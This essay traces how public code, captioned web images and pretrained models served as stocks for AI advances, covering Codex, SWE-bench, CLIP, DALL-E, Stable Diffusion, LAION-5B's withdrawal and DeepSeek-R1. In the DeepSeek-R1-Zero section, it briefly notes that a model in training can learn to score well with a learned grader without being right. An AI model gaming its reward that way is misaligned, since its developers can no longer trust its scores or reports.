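Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. The estimate accounts for poor-quality pages and for showing a model the same text several times. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. If training sets kept growing 2.6-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in 2027.

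That date is uncertain, partly because the estimate of the stock ranges from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Developers can also add text generated by other models, as Alibaba did for some of Qwen3's mathematics and code data. Text was much less scarce in 2020, when OpenAI built the largest language model in the world using less than half of its filtered web text.

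## Public code repositories and models that write programs, 2012 to 2026

GPT-3 could write simple computer programs, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it how. By then, programmers had put billions of lines of code online, along with English descriptions of what the code was for and tests to check whether it worked. Researchers had studied this material since at least 2012, but no model trained on it could regularly turn a description into a working program until 2021.

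### What programmers left on GitHub

A repository is a folder that holds a program's files and a record of every change to them. GitHub, which opened in 2008, stores repositories online and lets anyone read and copy the public ones. Each saved change, or commit, has a short message explaining it. Programmers also write comments in the code. In the language Python, a comment called a docstring describes in ordinary English what a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) should do. Many projects also include unit tests, which run a function on known inputs and check the results.

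Programmers write comments to help themselves and their colleagues understand the code, keep a history so they can undo mistakes, and write tests to check whether a change has broken something. A docstring followed by its function is also a training example that pairs a request with an answer, and a unit test can check a new answer automatically. Programmers produced these docstrings and tests in the course of their ordinary work, whereas Li's group had to pay for ImageNet's labels.

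The stock of public code grew quickly. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists a dataset from October 2016 that covers about 452 million commits in 16 million GitHub repositories. In May 2020, OpenAI collected code from 54 million repositories.

### Early models of code

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, suggested that real programs are mostly simple and repetitive, whatever a programming language allows in theory. They trained n-gram models on ten Java projects, about 15 million tokens in total, and measured how well the models predicted unseen code. Their measure was cross-entropy, a language model's loss in bits, so 3 bits correspond to a perplexity of 2³, or 8. English had a cross-entropy of just under 8 bits, a perplexity of about 250, and Java had 3 to 4 bits, a perplexity of 8 to 16.

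This comparison somewhat favors code, because each model was trained on other parts of the same project. Models did worse on projects they had not been trained on. Hindle and colleagues took this as evidence that the models learned each project's own habits and vocabulary as well as the rules of Java.

The group also built a tool that suggested the next token based on the previous two. They added its suggestions to those of Eclipse, a widely used program for writing Java, and tested the combination on 200 files. With ten suggestions shown at a time, the combination saved 120,750 keystrokes, compared with 95,318 for Eclipse alone.

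"On the Naturalness of Software" (2012) proposed treating code and English as two languages, with commit messages and comments as parallel text. Translation researchers had used the Canadian Hansards, parliamentary records in English and French, in much the same way. A program could then describe code in English, or find the code that best matched an English description. The proposal came close to OpenAI's Codex, released in 2021, which wrote code from English descriptions.

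In *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, Allamanis and Sutton (2013) used about 100 times as much code as Hindle had a year earlier. They collected 14,807 Java projects from GitHub, with 352 million lines, keeping only projects that someone had copied at least once, as a rough sign of quality. Their model trained on 1.1 billion tokens and reached 4.9 bits per token on projects it had never seen, compared with the 6 bits they quote for Hindle's models. That cuts perplexity from 64 to about 30, although they call it a tenfold drop.

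They also tried replacing every name and fixed value in the code with a placeholder, leaving only Java's grammar to predict. The model then stopped improving after about 100,000 lines, less than a thousandth of the training code. With the names left in, it kept improving over millions of lines, mainly by learning more of the names programmers use. Like Google's n-gram models of web text, the model could learn only a small part of what the data contained, because a model that sees two tokens at a time can't connect a docstring with the twenty lines of code below it.

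*A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) is a long overview of work with both n-gram models and neural networks. In the same year Rico Sennrich, who had worked on Edinburgh's translation systems, helped publish a dataset of Python functions and docstrings from GitHub. Other researchers trained Transformers on code in 2020. Researchers were therefore already using public code, but their programs mostly completed, searched or described code that people had written.

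### Codex

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs. The team collected every distinct Python file under 1 megabyte from 54 million public repositories, a total of 179 gigabytes. They removed files that a program had probably generated, files with very long lines and files with few letters or digits, which left 159 gigabytes. GPT-3's web text had needed heavier filtering.

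Codex has the same design as GPT-3 and is also trained to predict the next token. The team trained versions with 12 million to 12 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. They also added tokens for runs of spaces, which Python uses to show structure, and so needed about 30 percent fewer tokens to represent the code. The largest version started from an existing language model. According to the Codex paper, training that model and then training it further on code each took hundreds of petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

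The team wrote a benchmark called HumanEval, with 164 problems. Each gives a function's name, its docstring and a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published programming puzzles, which Codex might have memorised. BLEU, the usual score for translations, was a poor measure of correctness because programs that failed the tests often scored higher than programs that passed.

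HumanEval uses pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem passes all its tests. The team generated *n* programs for each problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated

pass@*k* = average over all problems of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them work. Its pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4. Three of the ten possible pairs of programs contain only failures, so its pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. If none of its programs solve a second problem, its average pass@2 over both problems is 0.35. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per problem.

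| Model | Parameters | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | up to 12 billion | 0% | near 0% |
| Tabnine (largest free version) | | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, smallest | 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Codex, medium | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, largest | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

(The summary of the paper gives slightly different figures of 11.4 percent for GPT-J and 70.2 percent for Codex with 100 attempts.)

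HumanEval was new, so there was no earlier trend from which to estimate how many years of progress Codex represented. The gap between Codex and Tabnine, a leading commercial code-completion tool, suggests a large advance over what programmers could already use, though Tabnine was not built for this kind of task.

The figure for 100 attempts depends on HumanEval's tests to pick out a program that works, but a programmer who wants a suggestion usually has no tests ready. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5 percent of the problems when the tests chose among 100 attempts. It solved 44.5 percent when the team instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

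### Which stock mattered

Chen and colleagues built Codex by training GPT-3 models, which had already learned from web text, on code. They expected the web text to help because HumanEval's instructions are in English. To their surprise, starting from a GPT-3 model gave no better final results than starting from scratch, but they kept doing it because it made training faster. They suggest that the code dataset may have been large enough to make the earlier training unnecessary.

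The scores in the table also suggest that training on code helped models write programs. The volunteer group EleutherAI trained its open model GPT-J on the Pile, a mixed collection of text that was about 8 percent GitHub code. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) lists software manuals and posts from the question site Stack Exchange among the Pile's other contents. A Codex model with a twentieth as many parameters did slightly better than GPT-J. Even the smallest Codex model solved a few problems with one attempt at each, while a GPT-3 model a thousand times its size solved none.

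Codex may still have needed English, and its training files contained a good deal of it in comments and docstrings. The paper gives no figures for its comparison between starting from GPT-3 and training from scratch. Still, web text seems mostly to have made training faster, and GPT-3 may have mattered most as evidence to OpenAI that the project was worth trying. If so, the missing pieces were the Transformer, which can relate a docstring to a whole function, and the belief that a large one trained on code would write working programs. The training run was a small expense for a company that had already paid for GPT-3.

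Codex used its data inefficiently. It learned from hundreds of millions of lines of code, more than any programmer reads in a career, yet Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex. Codex also struggled with long instructions. When the team chained simple steps such as "convert the string to lowercase" together, each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three.

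### Tests and bug fixes as training tasks

Chen and colleagues also used the tests in GitHub's repositories to create training problems. Many projects run their tests automatically after every change. The team ran these tests and recorded each function's inputs and outputs, which gave them problems with known answers. Millions of possible functions yielded only about 40,000 problems, because many functions don't take an input and return an output, and the data passing through others was hard to save. Another 10,000 problems came from programming contests and interview practice sites. Codex then tried every problem 100 times, and the team threw out those it never solved, as either too hard or too unclear. Training on the rest raised the largest model's single-attempt score from 28.8 to 37.7 percent.

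All these problems involved single functions. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues used the same kind of material to build SWE-bench, which tests work on whole programs. GitHub users report faults and request features in posts called issues, and programmers often link an issue to the change that resolves it. SWE-bench contains 2,294 pairs of issues and fixes from 12 Python projects. A model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark then runs the project's tests, including some that failed before the original fix and passed after it. The best model in the first paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the issues. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had checked by hand.

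Problems whose solutions a computer can check are also useful for training. SWE-Gym, which Jiayi Pan and colleagues released at the end of 2024, has 2,438 tasks from 11 other projects, each with the software needed to run its tests. The team had stronger models attempt the tasks and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful attempts, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0 to 20.6 percent. SWE-smith (2025) produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects by adding bugs to working code and keeping those that made a test fail. A model of the same size trained on successful attempts at these tasks scored 40.2 percent on the same benchmark.

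Both models learned partly by copying better ones, so the gains do not come from the repositories alone. DeepSWE (2025) is clearer evidence of the repositories' contribution because its model had no stronger one to copy. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes successful attempts more likely. Training on about 4,500 repository tasks raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 23 to 42 percent.

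These tasks fit the overhang model less well than Codex's training files do. The fixes and tests had existed for years, but someone had to install the right versions of the software each project depends on before the tests would run. SWE-smith's faults were also new, made for AI training. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, and few models could do that on whole repositories in 2023.

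SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value as a measure. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4 percent of these, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This is hard to avoid because developers collect training data from the same public repositories that contain the fixes. Such exposure may partly inflate the gains above, though it affects comparisons of one model before and after training less than comparisons between models from different companies.

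### Licences

Much public code carries an open-source licence, and many of these licences require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name and copyright notice. In 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, a paid coding assistant that used a version of Codex. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without those notices. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, had cited a study in which fewer than 0.1 percent of outputs matched the training code.

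In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim in the case under a law against removing copyright information from existing works. The court reasoned in Miller's opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), that Copilot generates new code, which never had such information attached. It refused to consider whether the companies had broken the same law by removing notices before training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument, as National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* explains. Two claims for breach of contract were still before the lower court.

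The ruling did not decide whether training on copyrighted code is lawful, as *Generated, Not Copied* (Khurana & Khurana, 2026) also stresses. The case has therefore not stopped AI developers from using public repositories, but a later judgment could restrict how much of the code in them they can use.

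## Captioned web images and text-to-image generation, 2021 and 2022

People who build web pages often include descriptions of their images in the page's code, called alternative text or alt text. Browsers show it when an image fails to load, screen readers read it aloud to blind visitors, and search engines use it to index the page. Web authors wrote alt text for these purposes, but an image and its alt text can also be used to train a program that generates images from written requests.

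Text-to-image programs improved quickly once developers trained them on captioned images from the web. OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021 and kept the model private. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on a good gaming graphics card.

### From paid captions to alt text

Earlier programs mostly learned from COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. Its makers paid people to write five captions for each picture, which gave good descriptions but kept the set small. The dataset sizes below come mainly from *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022).

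| Collection | English image–text pairs | Source of the text | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 330,000 | Paid workers | Yes |
| Conceptual Captions | 3 million | Alt text, heavily cleaned | Yes |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | Alt text, less strictly cleaned | Yes |
| YFCC100M | 100 million | Flickr users' titles and descriptions | Yes |
| DALL-E's training set | 250 million | Web | No |
| CLIP's training set | 400 million | Web | No |
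| ALIGN's training set | 1.8 billion | Alt text | No |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | Alt text | Yes |
| LAION-5B | 2.3 billion | Alt text | Yes |

Many titles in the large photo dataset YFCC100M are only file names, such as 20160716_113957.JPG. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) kept only the photographs with a title or description in English, which left 15 million, about as many as in ImageNet. To train their model, CLIP, they searched the web for images whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each.

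Researchers had tried to learn from such text long before. In 1999 one group trained a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents that contained images, and in 2016 another trained AlexNet on YFCC100M's titles and hashtags. The results were poor, so few others pursued the approach. A 2017 system that learned from web text identified only 11.5 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly without using ImageNet's labels. Several later attempts used just 100,000 to 200,000 images and a few days of computing.

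### How CLIP matches images to text

CLIP, which OpenAI announced together with DALL-E, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. The program then compares the two lists:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. Each training step compares every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every caption, for over a billion combinations. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others.

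Radford and colleagues had first tried training a network to predict each caption word for word. This is hard, because people can write many different things next to the same picture. A simpler network that predicted which words would appear, in any order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. Matching whole captions to images was four times as fast as that, so changing the task had about the same effect as using twelve times as much computing.

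CLIP labels a photograph by comparing it with the name of each category and picking the closest match. It labelled 76.2 percent of ImageNet images correctly without training on any of the contest's labelled pictures.

### Filtering Common Crawl

OpenAI released CLIP but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it. LAION, a German non-profit, used the model to build a public replacement from Common Crawl. Its software searched the archived pages for images with alt text and downloaded the images from their original addresses. About 300 small rented computers worked in parallel, each taking 10 to 15 minutes to process 10,000 links. At that rate, 50 billion links would take roughly four to six months.

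The software then dropped tiny images and very short texts, and CLIP scored the similarity between each remaining image and its text. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90 percent of 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs.

The filter made very noisy data usable for people outside the large companies. The CLIP models that Schuhmann and colleagues trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to OpenAI's. But Google had collected ALIGN's 1.8 billion pairs at about the time CLIP appeared, so a company with enough money evidently did not need the filter.

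### DALL-E's image tokens

DALL-E treats a picture as a continuation of its caption. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, trained it in two stages.

1. One network learns to compress a picture of 256 by 256 dots, which has 196,608 colour values, into a grid of 32 by 32 image tokens. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 8,192. A matching network turns the tokens back into a picture, with some loss of fine detail.
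2. A Transformer with 12 billion parameters learns to predict sequences that consist of up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens. It works much as GPT-3 does with ordinary text.

Given a new caption, the Transformer produces image tokens one at a time. For most of its tests, the team generated 512 images per caption and used CLIP to select the best match.

The team suspected that small datasets and small models had been holding the field back. Most earlier programs were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network draws pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Five judges voted on each comparison between DALL-E and DF-GAN, a recent GAN. DALL-E won on realism 90 percent of the time and on matching the caption 93 percent of the time. The test captions came from COCO, the dataset DF-GAN had trained on, while DALL-E had not used COCO's captions.

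DALL-E could also draw things that don't appear in COCO, such as a tapir made of accordion. It was less reliable with several objects. When prompted for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals.

### Diffusion and guidance

The programs that followed mostly used diffusion, a method that dates from 2015. Training takes a real picture and adds random noise in many small steps:

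noisier picture = √α × picture + √(1 − α) × random noise

If α is 0.99, each step keeps 99.5 percent of every colour value and adds a little noise. After 500 steps, about 8 percent of the original value is left and the picture looks like static. A network receives a noisy picture and its caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the estimated noise, and repeats this until the picture is clear.

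OpenAI's GLIDE, described by Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, combined diffusion with a recent technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one estimate with the caption and another without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without caption + *s* × (estimate with caption − estimate without caption)

If the two estimates for one dot are 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, and *s* is 3, the program uses 0.5. Higher values of *s* make pictures follow the caption more closely but vary less. To teach the network to work without a caption, the team blanked out 20 percent of the captions in a final round of training.

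Guidance was a small change that made a large difference. Nichol and colleagues compared a GLIDE model of 300 million parameters with one of 3.5 billion. Based on their judges' Elo ratings, the small model with guidance would beat the large one without it about 57 percent of the time on realism and 64 percent on matching the caption. The large model with guidance was better than either.

Comparing GLIDE with DALL-E is the best available test of how much diffusion itself helped, because both models were trained on the same data with roughly the same compute. Judges preferred GLIDE's images for realism 87 percent of the time and for matching the caption 69 percent of the time, even when CLIP was used to select DALL-E's best images.

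### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2, from April 2022, is built around CLIP. One network turns the caption into the list of numbers that CLIP would give a matching image, and a diffusion model turns that list into a picture. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) found in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* that the images were comparable in quality to GLIDE's and more varied.

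A month later Google announced Imagen. It processed captions with a version of Google's T5 language model, which had been trained only on web text, instead of with CLIP. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reported that enlarging the language model improved the pictures more than enlarging the diffusion model did. Imagen relied on both the text used to train T5 and about 860 million image–text pairs, almost half of them from LAION-400M.

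These models took a lot of computation to run because the network processes the whole image at every step. GLIDE took 15 seconds to make one image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen reduced the computation by generating an image of 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging it with further networks.

Stable Diffusion instead uses latent diffusion, which needs less computation because it adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the picture, as *Food-500 Cap* (2023) explains. According to the model card, a technical description released with Stable Diffusion, the compression reduces each side of the picture by a factor of eight and stores four numbers at each remaining point. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels therefore takes 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, or 48 times fewer. A separate network then expands the result into a full-size picture.

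Stable Diffusion's model card lists 150,000 GPU-hours of training on A100s. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, this would cost $300,000 to $600,000, about a tenth of the estimate for GPT-3. The training images came with captions from LAION-5B, so Stability AI did not have to pay for captioning.

### How far results jumped

The usual measure of picture quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A network trained to recognise objects turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and the spread of these numbers between a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones. With only one number per picture, it would be

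FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

A lower score is better. The full version also accounts for how the numbers vary together. The scores below are for 30,000 COCO captions.

| Program | Date | Trained on COCO? | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP-GAN | 2020 | Yes | 24.70 |
| XMC-GAN | January 2021 | Yes | 9.33 |
| DALL-E | January 2021 | No | 17.89 or about 28 |
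| GLIDE | December 2021 | No | 12.24 |
| Make-A-Scene | March 2022 | Yes | 7.55 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | No | 10.39 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | No | 7.27 |
| Parti | June 2022 | No | 7.23 |

By this measure, the largest improvement came from XMC-GAN, which learned from only 82,000 COCO photographs and their captions, without using web pairs. Zhang, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained it to match pictures with sentences, and parts of pictures with words, in a way that resembles CLIP. Over the next sixteen months, the best score improved by only 2.1 points, from XMC-GAN's 9.33 to Imagen's 7.27. On these figures, the general models caught up with the specialised ones but did not surpass them by much.

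FID scores vary between papers. Nichol and colleagues give DALL-E about 28, and Saharia and colleagues 17.89, so GLIDE improved on DALL-E's score by either more than half or about a third. Lost detail also made DALL-E's FID much worse. When DALL-E's developers slightly blurred both the real and the generated pictures, it beat the earlier GANs by about 6 points.

A more serious problem is that FID does not measure whether a picture matches its caption, and COCO's captions cover a narrow range of scenes. Imagen's developers tested models that used either T5 or CLIP to process captions, and the two scored about the same on COCO. But on DrawBench, the developers' own set of 200 harder prompts covering things such as counting, spatial positions, rare words and unlikely combinations, people preferred the T5 version in all 11 categories.

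The jump in what users could ask for was therefore probably larger than the jump in FID. But nobody had run a test like DrawBench on the earlier GANs, so there is no trend for working out how many years of progress the jump represents. At first, the gain in range also came with worse results on some narrow tasks. On a test of bird pictures, DALL-E's FID was nearly 40 points worse than that of the best specialised program.

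### Pairs, CLIP or diffusion?

Of the three, CLIP seems the easiest to replace. GLIDE also tested it as a way to steer diffusion, and judges preferred classifier-free guidance for both realism and caption match. Imagen then did better with a language model trained only on text. CLIP still mattered a good deal to Stable Diffusion, which used it to encode captions and was trained on images filtered with CLIP.

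The strongest direct evidence is for diffusion, since GLIDE did much better than DALL-E with the same data and similar compute. But diffusion was not essential. Google's Parti was a Transformer that predicted image tokens, as DALL-E did, and *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023) reports that Parti reached an FID of 7.23 without training on COCO, almost the same as Imagen's.

A general text-to-image program in 2021 probably needed a large number of captioned images. DALL-E, GLIDE, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all learned from hundreds of millions of them, while XMC-GAN, which did not, could be tested only on the kinds of scene its training captions described. The effect of the larger dataset is hard to separate from the effect of model size, because DALL-E increased both at once.

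Much of that stock of captioned images had been on the web for years. DALL-E's two main ingredients, image tokens and the Transformer, both dated from 2017. The main change between then and DALL-E was the example of GPT-2 and GPT-3. CLIP's developers cite GPT-3 and ask whether learning directly from web text could bring a similar breakthrough in vision. The missing requirements for DALL-E, as for GPT-3, seem to have been belief in scale and the money to act on it. Diffusion and guidance came afterwards and fit the overhang model better, because they got much more out of the same image-caption pairs without a larger training budget.

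### Rewritten captions and smaller training sets

Later work suggests that good captions can make up for having fewer images. Alt text often describes little of what a picture shows. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) gives the example of an image captioned "Great Deals at Online Police Auctions", which a captioning model described as a toy police car parked in a grassy field.

*On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested the effect on a smaller, higher-quality set of images. A captioning model wrote five new captions for each image, and training used one of these half the time and the original text otherwise. Training this way produced better pictures that matched their prompts more closely. The developers of PixArt-α, another image generator, replaced the original captions entirely.

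*Stretching Each Dollar* describes a model trained on 37 million images for $1,890 that reached an FID of 12.7 on COCO, close to GLIDE's 12.24. The training cost was less than a hundredth of the lower estimate for Stable Diffusion, and GLIDE's training set was almost seven times as large.

The low price leaves out what other people had already spent on the models this project relied on. Captioning models learned from large collections of image-caption pairs, and one widely used model, BLIP, was trained on part of LAION-5B. Some of the 37 million pictures were also the output of earlier image generators. The price is evidence of how cheap the method became, but it does not show that a small project could have done this in 2021.

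### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Because LAION collected its image-text pairs automatically, nobody had looked at most of them. An audit of LAION-400M found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google cited these findings as one reason for not releasing Imagen. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B only for academic research and advised against using it in deployed products without careful study.

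In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report. LAION (2023) pointed out that the dataset holds links and text, not the images.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs on 30 August 2024. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada had given LAION lists of hashes, which are short codes calculated from known abuse images and their web addresses. LAION compared these with hashes of its own entries, so it could find matches without opening any images. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and concludes that automatic filters alone can't reliably keep such material out of a dataset of this size.

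Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on the old version. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing those models where feasible, and Runway, which had worked with Stability AI, later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

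## Pretrained models as a stock: the jump in reasoning, 2024 to 2026

A pretrained language model is the result of a training run that may have cost millions of dollars. Its owner can copy the model and train it further without paying for that run again. If a cheap extra round of training makes the model much more capable, the compute used for pretraining has acted as a stock, as gaming chips and web text did in earlier cases.

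The main candidate for a sudden advance in this period is the group of reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. These models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. The change is clear on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores on the 2024 problems of 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and 79.2 percent for the December version of o1. o1-preview, released between the two, scored 44.6 percent.

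OpenAI has not published which pretrained model o1 started from or what the extra training cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both for R1, a comparable model that it released four months after o1-preview.

### Rewarding correct answers

The method is the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSWE's developers later used on repository tasks. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the solution is code. The reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so nobody has to write out the reasoning.

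DeepSeek's version compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, while limiting how far the model can change at once.

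If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 will contain a correct solution. At a success rate of 15 percent, 93 percent of groups will. The method therefore depends heavily on how good the pretrained model is.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried a simpler form of this in 2022, with a method called STaR. They had GPT-J write out its reasoning for each question, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on it. When GPT-J got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. On common-sense questions, the trained model did about as well as a model 30 times larger that had learned to answer directly, but it got only 10.7 percent of school mathematics problems right.

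In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested process supervision, which grades each step of a solution. People marked about 800,000 steps, and the team trained a second model on these marks to grade solutions. This grader picked out correct solutions better than one trained only on final answers. The marking took a lot of human work, and the team used the grader to choose among solutions, not to improve the model that wrote them. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for its reasoning problems because a model in training can find ways to score well without being right.

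### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero using only rewards, with no worked solutions. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 solutions per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as the model went back over its work more often.

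*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of V3's pretraining. Both papers assume a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | $5.3 million |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Further work to produce R1 | 46,000 | $92,000 |

The reinforcement learning took 3.8 percent as many chip-hours as the pretraining. This excludes salaries and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model, for which it gives no cost. Even if those had doubled the cost of the reinforcement learning, it would still have been far less than the cost of pretraining.

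It is less clear that the stock had gone unused for long. DeepSeek released R1 only about a month after V3. GPT-4 had appeared 18 months before o1-preview, but nobody outside OpenAI could test whether it would have responded as well to reinforcement learning. V3-Base was also trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this material with helping the base model to propose plausible solutions. Part of what reinforcement learning drew on may therefore have been quite new.

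Pretrained models were already in use, since companies were selling access to them. They were an overhang only in the looser sense that existing methods extracted just part of what they contained, as was true of translated documents in 2014.

### Training on 1,000 examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used even less additional training. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning for each. After removing badly formatted questions and most of those that two Qwen models could already solve, they chose 1,000 examples from 50 subject areas. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba, to reproduce the reasoning in these examples.

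Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. Only about 54 percent of the training examples had correct answers, according to the team's automatic grader. The model probably learned to work through problems at length using knowledge it already had, since it could hardly have learned much new mathematics from so few examples, nearly half of them wrong.

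The seven chip-hours don't include the compute used to make Gemini a reasoning model. Someone had to produce good examples of long reasoning first, so s1 does not show that anyone could have gotten the same result for a few dollars in 2023.

### Was the ability already in the base model?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, as in the pass@*k* scores for Codex. If training adds new ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts.

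The trained models usually did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with tens or hundreds. These are the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems held back from training:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

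On AIME, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that another group had trained solved 19, all among those 23. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given 1,024 attempts can sometimes guess the right one. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems and found that, for most of those the base model had solved, at least one solution used valid reasoning.

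The pattern has exceptions. On an easier mathematics test, models trained with each of the six methods the team compared scored slightly higher than the base model even at 256 attempts. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not. The team trained its own models fairly briefly and left open whether models trained for much longer would surpass the base model. It also found that copying a stronger model's reasoning, as s1 did, can add ability the base model lacked.

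Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested longer training in *ProRL* (2025), running a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. A reference copy keeps a model from drifting too far during training, and they reset this copy periodically so that the model could keep changing. On some puzzles the starting model failed at every attempt, while the trained one was nearly always right. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, longer training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue's group had found.

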